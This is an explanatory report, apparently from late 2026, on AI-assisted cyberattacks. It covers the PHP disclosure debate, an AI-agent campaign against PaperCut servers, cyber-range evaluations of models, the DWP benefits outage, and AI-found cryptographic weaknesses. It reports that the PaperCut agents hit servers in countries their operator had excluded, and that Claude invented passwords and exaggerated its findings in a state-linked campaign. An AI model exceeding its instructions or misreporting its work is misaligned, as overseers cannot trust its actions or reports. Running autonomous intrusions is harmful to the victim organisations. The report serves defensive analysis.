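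Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that Wednesday while they waited for the fix. Others spent the day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the right package and how to check that it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The Internet Archive, which preserves old copies of web pages, went down briefly. Its founder, Brewster Kahle, said staff had used Claude to write fixes for their older versions of PHP and other AI models to run simulated attacks on the patched versions.

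The mass hacking that Whittaker had expected didn't happen, partly because the flaws were hard to exploit. But *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that hackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls and then broke into a network connected to the US government.

The patches also left many machines unprotected, because PHP's official updates cover only version 8.2 and later. An analysis that Greig cites found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive updates. Researchers at Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch, which would leave them exposed indefinitely.

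Even well-run sites had to patch again. Two days after the October release, someone publicly disclosed another serious PHP flaw, and the fix was not due until 19 November, almost four weeks later (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). PHP's developers fixed seven critical flaws that day, including one that existed because an October patch had been incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

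### When a rumour is enough

Chainguard's discovery had a precedent. In August Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, said he had given his own AI agents a vague description of a flaw that was still secret. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as saying that they found the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about". He could have used it well before the public patch.

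A rumour helps because it removes most of the search. Someone looking for flaws has millions of programs to choose from and doesn't know which ones contain anything worth finding, so after a day without results it usually makes sense to try another. Someone who hears that PHP has a critical flaw can spend their whole budget on PHP, and knows to look harder if the first search fails. Even a responsible warning can therefore be risky. Before the October release, the PHP Foundation told users to prepare for patches to two critical flaws, which gave administrators time to get ready but also showed attackers where to look.

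The evidence that a rumour is enough comes mostly from experts. Madhavapeddy knows OCaml far better than most attackers do, and Chainguard's staff are software security professionals. Rumours and a leaked video also circulated around the world in the days before the PHP release, but when the foundation examined several supposed exploits on the evening of 20 October, it found none that worked. Attackers have to exploit a flaw as well as find it, and these two flaws were difficult to exploit. But attackers with a working exploit would have had little reason to publish it, so the foundation could easily have missed any that worked.

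Coordinated disclosure depends on telling only the people who need to prepare. That may be three people for a small program, but for PHP it included hosting companies, software distributors, security firms and a network provider, and the risk of a leak grows with each of them. Open-source projects also usually write their code in public, so a change that fixes a secret flaw can be visible for days before the official release, and automated tools can watch for it.

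Madhavapeddy concluded that projects have to patch and release faster, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). According to a reader's summary under Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy also wants projects to develop security fixes in private and network companies to block attacks while users update. He also asked for access to Anthropic's restricted models, because volunteer maintainers often have weaker tools than the people who might attack them.

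Others want to keep the present system. Writing for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI doesn't remove the need for a process run by people who trust one another. Whittaker thinks the PHP case supports this, because the largest hosts had patches in time and the early attacks stayed limited. Krazit thinks the process broke down "at the moment of truth". Whittaker has the better argument about October, because if Calif had published in August, attackers would have had the details before PHP had a fix. But nine weeks is a long time to rely on nobody else finding the flaw. Long embargoes will probably have to shrink to the time it takes to write and test the fix.

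### The PaperCut campaign

The attack on PaperCut shows what one person can do after an ordinary advisory, without a leak. PaperCut is software that schools and offices use to manage printers and charge for printing. It often has full control of the server it runs on and a connection to the system that holds everyone's accounts, so a break-in can give an attacker access to the whole network. On 27 August 2026, PaperCut published an advisory about two flaws.

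Four days later someone began working on them. GreyNoise, a company that watches for attacks with a worldwide network of decoys, had been tracking this person's server since early July and believes the operator speaks Russian. According to its reconstruction, at 14:44 UTC on 31 August the operator created an empty workspace and downloaded the advisory and the patched and unpatched versions of the program. The AI agents compared the two versions and developed exploits. They also built a small practice network with a vulnerable PaperCut server and eight invented users, while a separate workflow collected the addresses of real servers.

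The agents broke into their first real victim, in Australia, at 18:39, just under four hours after the start. By 21:00 they had domain administrator rights there, which gave them control over every account and computer on the organisation's network. At 08:30 the next morning, hundreds of agents working in parallel began the main campaign. They broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. When a bug in the attack software interrupted the theft of passwords that afternoon, the agents found and fixed it themselves. The last break-in that GreyNoise recorded was on 2 September, about two days after the operator opened the empty workspace.

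GreyNoise counted 440 compromised servers belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries and to some victims it couldn't name. Almost half of the servers, 204, were in education, probably because so many schools use PaperCut. Ezra and Zhang argue that criminals used to rely on automated mass attacks against small organisations because a skilled person's time was too expensive to spend exploring a school's network by hand. In one case an agent went from first access to full control of an American high school's network in seven minutes.

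The agents did much more than write code. A second investigation, Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, describes software that merged target lists, removed duplicates and checked which servers were reachable. It also sorted failed attacks by cause, so that the operator could deal with each kind separately. A human team would need somebody to do this tedious work, which becomes the main job when there are hundreds of victims.

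The operator used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek inside Codex, an OpenAI program that lets a model run commands and edit files. The model was open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. OpenAI can close an account used for hacking, but DeepSeek can't take back a model that people have already copied. As Ezra and Zhang point out, the model was also cheap and not one of the leading American models. Restrictions on the strongest systems, such as Anthropic's on Mythos, would have made no difference here.

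The operator did not fully control the operation. The agents were given a list of 28 countries to avoid, including Russia, China and several former Soviet states, but GreyNoise's table puts 20 of the 440 compromised servers in countries on the list, nine of them in South Africa. Ezra and Zhang write that the agents ignored the instruction. GreyNoise calls the cause uncertain. The operator matched addresses to countries with a free database, and errors in such databases could also explain the result.

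The agents took passwords or similar credentials from 280 of the servers, about 64%, and deeper system secrets from 147, or 33%, but they gained control of the whole network at only 12 organisations. The operator hadn't yet followed up on every break-in, so the agents didn't necessarily fail at the rest. GreyNoise doesn't know whether the plan was to sell the access or use it later. Ordinary defences helped. A Cloudflare filter that blocks suspicious web requests stopped the attack on at least one server, and one of the agents' routes to full control worked only where the victim hadn't patched two flaws from 2021.

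### Seven or thirty days to patch

Many organisations set a deadline for installing patches, commonly seven days for critical flaws and 30 days for others. This works if attackers usually take longer than the deadline to exploit a flaw. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts, struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch. A hospital that followed a 30-day rule would have been protected at least 29 days before the attack. The table compares WannaCry with the two attacks of 2026, assuming that an organisation patches on the last day its rule allows.

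| Attack | Timing relative to the patch or advisory | 30-day rule | 7-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | 59 days after | In time | In time |
| PaperCut, 2026 | 4 to 6 days after | Too late | Too late |
| PHP, 2026 | First attempt 4 days before; many more soon after | Too late | Too late |

The PaperCut case is the clearest. A seven-day deadline counted from the advisory would have fallen on 3 September, the day after the last recorded break-in, so all 395 victims could have been following a strict seven-day policy. With PHP, if the attempt on 17 October used a working exploit, even a site that patched within minutes of the release may have been open to attack for four days. A site that took seven days to patch would have been open for 11, and one that took 30 days for 34. Moses, whom Ezra and Zhang quote, wrote that such a deadline "assumes a delay that no longer exists".

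Cutting every patching deadline to a day would bring more of the failures that hurried patching can cause, with no benefit for the many flaws that attackers never use. But flaws that let a stranger take over a machine from the internet, like those in PHP and PaperCut, are obvious candidates for a shorter deadline.

Limiting who can reach a machine, as Chichester advised for systems that can't be patched, also protects it while its owner waits for a patch. The PaperCut operator picked targets with a service that lists machines open to the internet, so a school whose print server could be reached only from its own network would not have been listed. Filters such as Cloudflare's can block known attacks within minutes, and owners can easily remove them if they cause problems. A public website is harder to protect because it has to accept visitors. Hundreds of PHP sites were switched off for part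 of a day, which is effective, but a benefits office or a hospital can't do that every time a critical patch comes out.

### Tests of whole intrusions

PaperCut is only one campaign, and criminals don't publish their failures, so controlled tests give a better idea of how often a model can complete an intrusion. The AI Security Institute runs such tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. Its main range imitates a company's network, and a full attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. Each step depends on earlier ones, so a model that is good at individual puzzles can still get stuck.

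In March 2026 the institute published a comparison of seven models released over 18 months. It let each model use up to 10 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and an attacker could do the same with more money and no extra skill. The models did much worse on a second range, which imitates an industrial control system. The best model completed an average of fewer than two of the seven steps on that range.

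A month later the institute tested Mythos Preview, which became the first model to finish the company range. It completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, with a larger budget than in the earlier comparison, averaged 16. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so these figures probably understate what the best models can do now.

The ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended network. They have no security staff watching for intruders and no software that shuts out a suspicious account. A model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. The designers have also made sure that a route to full control exists, which an attacker on a real network can't count on. The institute therefore said it couldn't tell whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems.

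Early real attacks suggest that these omissions matter. In another campaign, which Amazon described in February, a Russian-speaking criminal used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker moved on when security was stronger and, once inside a network, "largely failed" at anything beyond the simplest routes, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Six months later, the PaperCut agents could write their own exploits from an advisory, though a web filter still stopped them at least once.

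How reassuring this is depends on the target. A large bank has people watching its network day and night, so a range without defenders exaggerates what an AI agent could do there. The range is fairly realistic for the many schools that have nobody watching at 08:30 UTC. That is the middle of the night in the United States, where the PaperCut agents found the most victims.

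## AI-assisted attacks on government services and infrastructure

Nine days before Metreweli's speech, staff at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) detected an attack on its systems. Four days later, Burnham told MPs that the attacker had used AI. If he was right, AI-assisted disruption had already reached a service that millions of people depend on. The DWP pays Britain's state pension and most of its working-age benefits, and it spends more than any other government department.

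### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) detected the incident on the night of Thursday 26 November, according to the AP report *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026). Accounts differ on when it took its services offline. *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack* (Constantin, 2026) gives Thursday, while *UK senior minister warns of risk of more cyber-attacks amid DWP hack* (The News International, 2026) counts Sunday as the third day, which would make Friday the first. The earliest official statement, *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026), went up at 08:11 on Friday, after the department had taken services offline, but didn't name the day of the shutdown. If staff detected the attack on Thursday night,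 the shutdown came late that night or early on Friday.

Staff got their internal systems back on Friday, but the public portal stayed closed, according to ThreatRoundup's *DWP Confirms It Was a Cyber-Attack as the Benefits Portal Stays Dark* (2026). On Saturday the department, which had until then called it an "incident", confirmed a cyberattack. People couldn't log in to their accounts for the state pension or for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. The 8.4 million claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, couldn't reach their online journals, where they report changes and exchange messages with the department. About 2.5 million payments a day continued, according to Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026).

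The portal stayed closed from Sunday to Tuesday. On Wednesday 2 December, the department brought Universal Credit back online, but not pensions or Personal Independence Payment, and warned that access might be patchy, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform* (2026). It still couldn't check new claimants' identities online, according to *Universal Credit Website Back Online* (Carter, 2026). Some services were still unavailable on Thursday, a week after the attack. *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* (Peters, 2026) reports that the department promised nobody would lose money because of something they couldn't do during the outage.

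The outage was hardest on people whose payments depend on information they supply. The tax authority tells the department what most employees earn, but self-employed claimants have to report their income every month. The department asked them to come to a jobcentre or had a case manager phone them, according to a later ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). Others needed to start a claim or report a change. Citizens Advice's *If you’ve been affected by the DWP cyber attack* gives advice on backdating new claims and avoiding sanctions (benefit cuts for missing a requirement). It also covers scams, because criminals can easily pose as the department while its website is down.

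The department switched off these services itself to protect personal data, so it is unclear how much damage the attacker did or could have done. On Saturday the department described "an attempt" to gain unauthorised access, but the later ministerial answer mentions suspicious activity "within our systems", which suggests that the intruder gained at least some access. Burnham said there was no evidence so far that anyone had taken personal data, though some of the affected systems held it. That is only mildly reassuring after four days, because investigators must check records of everything that left the network, and a careful intruder deletes some of them.

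### What Burnham said about AI

On Monday 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a panel of MPs that questions the Prime Minister, that "the speed and nature of the activity" pointed to AI. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that later in the same answer he said the government was "confirming" that AI had enabled the attack. The official summary that day, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), reported only his view that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI tools, and noted that investigations were continuing. Pat McFadden, the Work and Pensions Secretary, told the Commons that "we believe" AI tools had enabled the attack.

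Burnham had probably restated the inference more firmly, since Downing Street had little reason to soften its wording to "suggested" on the same day if the government had confirmed AI involvement. He may, however, have had secret evidence for the stronger claim. As Martin notes, ministers didn't identify the agency that made the assessment. They also didn't explain whether AI had helped human hackers or an AI agent had carried out the intrusion.

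The attack was politically useful before anyone had explained it. Burnham was launching an international proposal on AI safety that day. Louis Mosley of the software company Palantir called the attack a wake-up call and said defence still works at "analogue speed". Palantir holds more than £600 million in contracts with the health service, the Ministry of Defence and police forces, according to AIAIAI.FYI, so it stands to gain if the government buys more software.

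### What speed can show

Very fast activity shows that a program carried it out, but programs that don't use AI are fast too. A simple scanner can send thousands of requests a second. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, which was only 376 bytes long, infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within about ten minutes.

Fast adaptation is much better evidence. Suppose an intruder runs a command on a department's server, gets an error message specific to that server, and runs a corrected command five seconds later. Suppose this continues for hours on dozens of machines. An ordinary script can handle only the errors its author foresaw. A human expert can handle unexpected ones but needs time to read the message and type a new command. An AI agent can handle unexpected errors quickly, as the PaperCut agents did when they repaired their own attack software. A large team of people with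 well-prepared tools could produce some of the same pattern, so even this evidence isn't conclusive. Burnham didn't say which kind of speed he meant.

How strongly an attack's speed points to AI also depends on how common AI-assisted attacks are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 300 serious attacks involve AI, and that 90% of those are very fast, compared with 30% of the others. That makes 90 fast attacks with AI and 60 without, so a fast attack has a 60% chance of involving AI. If half of all attacks involve AI and the other rates stay the same, the chance rises to 75%. With numbers like these, speed is enough to describe AI involvement as "suggested", but not enough to justify "confirming".

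A slow attack can also involve AI. The attacker may have used a model weeks earlier to write a convincing email or an exploit, then done the rest by hand.

### Evidence that would settle it

Investigators can start with the department's own logs, which record which account ran which command and when. The timestamps let them measure how quickly the intruder reacted to surprises, but they would still have to infer what was producing the behaviour.

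An attacker's tools can provide direct evidence that AI was used. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described LameHug, malware that hackers had emailed to government officials. It contained written instructions for Qwen, a language model developed in China. The malware sent these to the model over the internet and ran the commands it returned, which gathered details about the computer and copied documents. LameHug also shows that AI involvement can be trivial, since a programmer could have written those few commands into the malware in advance.

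An AI company's records can reveal even more, because they may contain the attacker's requests. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic could read the group's exchanges with Claude, so it could estimate that the model had done 80 to 90% of the work. It also found that Claude had sometimes invented passwords or exaggerated its findings. If an AI company found an account that had issued the same commands as the DWP's intruder at the same times, there would be little room for dispute.

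Such records may not exist. A person who downloads an open-weight model, as the PaperCut operator did, can run it without any company seeing the requests. The NCSC says attackers also buy access through illegal resellers, in which case the AI company may see only the reseller's account. The DWP investigators may therefore never find proof, even if Burnham was right.

### AI involvement and attribution

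Attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack, usually relies on clues such as servers the attackers have used before, distinctive code, working hours and the choice of victims. An intelligence agency may also have a source inside the group. None of this evidence necessarily shows whether the group used AI. McFadden declined to name a suspect and said attribution would take time, according to Constantin.

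Evidence that an attacker used AI does little to identify them, because criminals and governments can use the same models and tools. AI may also remove some of the usual clues. An agent works through the night, so its hours of activity don't reveal the operator's time zone. It writes fluent English whatever the operator's first language is. Two unrelated groups that download the same tool will leave similar traces. But a commercial AI account can help investigators, since somebody had to register and pay for it.

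If a government knows that an AI agent ran the attack, it can prepare its defenders for faster, more persistent attempts. It needs to know who was responsible before it can prosecute someone, impose sanctions or complain to a foreign government. MI6 is better placed to help identify who was responsible than to help detect an agent, because an informant can reveal who gave the order even when the logs don't show it.

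### Canada's export-permit system

On the same day, Canada made a similar claim about the use of AI in a breach of NEXCOL, its foreign ministry's export-permit system, according to ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026). Companies use NEXCOL to apply to export controlled goods, including weapons and technology with military uses.

Unlike in Britain, the main danger here is the theft of information. Few people would notice if NEXCOL were unavailable for a week, but an application for an export permit normally identifies the goods, the foreign buyer and the final user, so an intruder who copied the files could learn which countries were buying what. That would interest a foreign intelligence service, and perhaps a commercial rival. Such interest is weak evidence of who did it, though, because criminals also steal such files to sell them or demand a ransom.

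Like Burnham's statement, a statement that the intruder used AI tools does not explain what the AI did, how officials know or who was operating it. The timing also does not establish that the attacks were part of a single campaign. When many attackers use the same free tools, two governments can report similar attacks on the same day even if different attackers were responsible.

### The NCSC's "marked rise"

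Two days before the DWP detected its intruder, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs that connect an AI model to ordinary hacking tools and let the model decide what to try next. Developers built them for security teams to test their own defences, and attackers have adopted them. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime, while others gave the attackers a foothold for further work by agents or people.

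The framework attracting the most attention was Artex, which attackers reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The NCSC named five others and said they were all faster, cheaper and more thorough than a human attacker working without such tools, and learned immediately from failure. For now they are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that future versions might be stealthier. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) gives the fullest account.

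Burnham gave the only figure, telling MPs that the NCSC had logged more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. I would trust the direction of this figure more than its size, because he didn't give the underlying counts. A rise from six attacks in six months to seven in November would fit his statement, and so would a rise from 600 to 700. Some of the increase may also come from better recognition, since analysts who know what Artex looks like in a log can identify attacks that they would previously have recorded as ordinary scanning.

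### Old weaknesses and new flaws

Metreweli described a race to patch flaws that AI had discovered, while the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses behind the recent attacks were "new or novel". It said organisations could prevent nearly all of these attacks by following established advice. One of its examples was a forgotten key, a password-like code that lets one program use another. Such a key might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an AI agent can find it in minutes.

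Both can be right, because AI helps with two kinds of search. An agent can look for an unknown flaw in a program's code, or check thousands of organisations for a known one. The second search is easier, so it is unsurprising that attackers with cheap tools prefer it. This may also explain an apparent contradiction in the official statements. On 3 November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws AI was finding, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported more attacks since September, but on weaknesses that had been there all along.

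The distinction matters because the two problems need different defences.

| | Old weaknesses (the NCSC's emphasis) | New flaws (Metreweli's emphasis) |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A forgotten key, or a patch that nobody installed | The flaw in Ghost before Claude found it |
| Who has to act first | The organisation that runs the system | The software's maker, who has to write a patch |
| Useful defences | Remove old keys and accounts, install existing patches, require a second proof of identity at login | Write and install patches faster, filter suspicious requests |
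| What helps with both | Keep machines off the public internet where possible, and watch for intruders | The same |

Once a new flaw has a patch, it also becomes an old weakness for anyone who hasn't installed the patch. PaperCut's victims were in that position after four days.

In January 2026 the British government acknowledged that it couldn't meet its target of securing all government organisations against known vulnerabilities and attack methods by 2030. It described the risk to the public sector as "critically high" (Martin, 2026, *British government takes services offline following ‘cyber incident’*). Its new cyber security bill would tighten the rules for health, energy and water services, but Burnham promised only a review of whether the same rules should apply to government services.

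The balance between the two problems may be changing. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December the NCSC warned of "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest practice network. The institute had not planted a flaw for the models to find, which removes one reason to doubt such tests. The NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. A week earlier it had focused on old weaknesses, so its advice was already moving towards Metreweli's concern.

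Neither the MI6 chief nor the NCSC can yet cite the DWP attack as supporting evidence, because the government hasn't disclosed how the attacker got in. The attacker could have used a new flaw, a known flaw left unpatched or an employee's stolen password.

### From office computers to control systems

The DWP's computers handle information. If they stop working, people can't report their earnings or start a claim, but the department can turn to telephones and paper. The control systems of a power or water company operate physical equipment. At a water treatment works, for example, a sensor measures the chlorine in the water. A small industrial computer compares the reading with a target and speeds up or slows down a pump, while an operator watches the result on a screen.

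An attacker who wants to interfere with that pump usually starts in the company's office network, perhaps with a stolen password. The attacker then has to cross into the control network, which a careful company keeps separate, and work out which of hundreds of labels refers to the chlorine pump and what a safe setting looks like. A change may still do no harm, because the pump has a maximum speed, alarms go off, and staff test the water. Stopping the equipment is much easier than making it do something specific and dangerous.

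Attackers have disrupted infrastructure without AI. In December 2015, hackers who had been inside the networks of three Ukrainian electricity companies for months took over operators' computers and opened circuit breakers, cutting off power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

AI could shorten the months of preparation. A model can read thousands of pages of equipment manuals, translate them and match the labels on a control screen to engineering drawings stolen from the office network. It has more trouble with testing. The PaperCut agents practised on a copy of the software, where mistakes had no consequences, but few attackers have a copy of a water works, and a mistake on the real one may alert the operators. A state with money and engineers can build a replica, so AI may help states sooner than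 small groups with this kind of attack.

The defences differ as well. The DWP closed its portal for six days and still paid people, but a water company can't turn off the supply while it investigates. It can disconnect its control network from its office network, and it needs staff who can run the pumps by hand.

An attack on office computers can cripple an essential service. In 2021 criminals broke into the business network of Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half of the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days as a precaution, although the criminals hadn't taken over its controls. In 2024 an attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, delayed more than 11,000 appointments and contributed to a patient's death, according to a ministerial statement in UK Parliament's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026). Metreweli's warning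 about infrastructure could therefore come true even if AI doesn't understand power stations, because an AI that is good at breaking into office computers could seriously harm a hospital.

### Evidence of AI in attacks on infrastructure

There is good evidence that attackers have used AI against the offices and data of infrastructure operators. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese group had used Claude for nine months in a campaign against Vietnam, and appeared to have compromised telecommunications companies, government databases and systems for managing agriculture. Its November 2025 report described attacks on roughly 30 organizations, including chemical manufacturers and government agencies, though the attackers got into only a few of the targets. Anthropic makes the model used in both cases, so it has the best evidence, but outsiders can't inspect most of it.

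There is little public evidence of AI being used in attacks on the systems that control power or water. One of the best documented attempts failed. In 2026 Dragos, an industrial security company, described an intruder who had broken into the office network of the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and used Claude to explore it. Claude found a server connected with the utility's industrial systems, identified it as important and tried lists of likely passwords. None of them worked, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder had reached the controls. The case is still worrying because Claude picked out the industrial server without being asked to look for one, and an attacker who knows nothing about water treatment might once have overlooked it.

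AI played at most a small part in the most serious recent attack on a European power system. On 29 December 2025, hackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people. They damaged control equipment at the farms, so the grid operator lost contact with the sites, but the farms kept generating and the heat stayed on. Some of the equipment still had its default password, the kind of old weakness the NCSC describes. Poland's computer emergency team suspected that a language model had written the core of one file-erasing program, which the hackers used the same day against a manufacturing company, not against the farms.

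Shortly before the DWP attack, hackers targeted software that supermarkets use across Europe, and meat suppliers in Britain said their fridges then warmed up overnight. Pylas lists this among Britain's recent cyber incidents but doesn't connect it with AI. The incident shows that attackers can affect the food supply through equipment that is easier to reach than a power station.

NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) describes AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure as a future threat, expected by 2028. The lack of public cases isn't strong evidence of safety, because operators of power and water systems often keep attacks secret and an intruder preparing for a future conflict would try to stay hidden. The models are also improving quickly. Their low scores on the AI Security Institute's industrial range date from March, and two models have since solved the institute's hardest network.

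## The threat to encryption

A successful attack on cryptography could spread much more widely than an attack on one water company, because banks, hospitals, power companies and armies all use the same few mathematical methods to protect their messages. That is probably why Metreweli listed cryptography beside weapons and infrastructure. Three days before she spoke, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods now in use.

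### Logging in to a bank

When a customer opens a bank's website, the browser and the bank's computer have to agree on a secret key, even though strangers may be listening. They can do this by exchanging numbers. Suppose both start with 2 and 29, which are public. The browser secretly picks 5, raises 2 to the power of 5 to get 32, divides by 29 and sends the remainder, 3. The bank secretly picks 8, does the same calculation and sends 24. The browser then raises 24 to the power of 5, and the bank raises 3 to the power of 8. Both divide the result by 29 and get a remainder of 7, which is their shared key.

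An eavesdropper sees the 3 and the 24, but needs the 5 or the 8 to calculate the key. Finding the 5 means working out which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 3, which is easy with only 28 possibilities to try. Real connections use numbers hundreds of digits long, or a related kind of arithmetic on elliptic curves, and nobody has published a way to do this on an ordinary computer in a useful time. RSA, another common method, depends on a similar imbalance. Multiplying two prime numbers is easy, but working out the primes from the result is very hard, as AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* explains. Once the browser and the bank share a key, they use it to scramble the password, the balance and everything else they exchange.

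The browser must also check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The bank proves its identity with a digital signature, a number it computes from a message and a private key that only the bank has. Anyone can check the signature with the bank's matching public key. A company that browser makers trust has already signed a statement that this public key belongs to the bank. Software makers also sign each update, and a phone installs it only if the signature is valid.

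An attacker who breaks the encryption can read the customer's traffic. One who breaks the signatures can pose as the bank and collect passwords if they can also redirect the customer's connection, for example by controlling a café's Wi-Fi. They could also forge a software update. This may be the worst case, because one forged signature could work on millions of devices, and the maker would normally repair those devices through updates.

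### Code flaws, mathematical attacks and quantum computers

Software can implement a sound encryption method incorrectly. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a mistake in a widely used encryption program that let strangers read parts of a server's memory, sometimes including its private keys. The encryption method itself was sound, so operators only had to install a patch and replace their keys.

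A better mathematical attack on an encryption method affects every program that uses it, however well written the program is. The best published attack on a common 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2^128 steps. A machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years to finish it. The same machine would need about 40,000 years for an attack that took 2^100 steps, and about two weeks for one that took 2^80. Cryptographers would call the curve "broken" in both cases, because it would be weaker than its designers intended, but only the second attack would let anybody read a message.

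A large quantum computer would also defeat these methods. In 1994 Peter Shor showed how such a machine could factor large numbers efficiently, and his approach works on elliptic curves too. Nobody has yet built one big enough. Semafor's *Cryptography must prepare for quantum computing, Google warns* reports that Google wants cryptography to be ready by 2029, and that the quantum computing scientist Scott Aaronson agreed this "would be wise". The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that quantum computers have no known efficient way to solve. The US standards body NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024.

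| Problem | Who is affected | Remedy | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in one program's code | Users of that program | A patch and perhaps new keys | Hours to months |
| A better attack on a method | Everyone who uses the method | Longer keys, or a different method | Years, if the method has to go |
| A large quantum computer | Everyone who uses RSA or elliptic curves | Post-quantum methods | Years, but the work can start before the machine exists |

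AI has begun to find mathematical attacks as well as flaws in code. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two that researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature method meant to resist quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the cipher used for most everyday encryption. Neither attack affected any system in use.

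Outsiders can check some of these claims more easily than others. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. The AES result is a subtler gain in speed. A computer-checked proof can help verify it, but human experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

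### What the companies disclosed

On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on some uses of lattices, the mathematics behind leading post-quantum methods. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that the attack would need an enormous quantum computer and that the NCSC said it did not threaten post-quantum cryptography.

In the second announcement, on 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that these were not "an immediate and widespread threat". According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA also told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use.

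Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the discoverers in a joint statement on 5 December, the day of Metreweli's speech (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics rather than in anyone's program, and "have always existed". The companies said the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and "aren't an immediate threat to the public". They withheld the names of the affected methods, their techniques and the exact dates of discovery.

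Whitehouse of the NCSC called the discovery "new" and "valid", but said he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it and that members of the public "should not worry about their bank account security" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). This supports the companies' reassurance, though the NCSC had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels.

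Others tried to work out which method was affected. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography in the programming language Go, studied which methods the NSA wanted removed. He inferred that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256, a curve used across much of the internet, was "broken" in the cryptographers' sense. Soghoian (2026), who collects these accounts in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns that they may not be accurate. The accounts are consistent with one another, but the people involved may have heard the same rumours, and neither the companies nor the NSA has confirmed any of it.

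The amount of computing power an attack needs may explain why officials call the matter urgent but also say there is no immediate threat. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies haven't cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. If breaking each key took a huge amount of computing, a state could attack a few valuable ones, such as a software maker's signing key, but not the connections of millions of bank customers. The attack could also come to need less computing as mathematicians and AI models improve it.

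### The request for a pause

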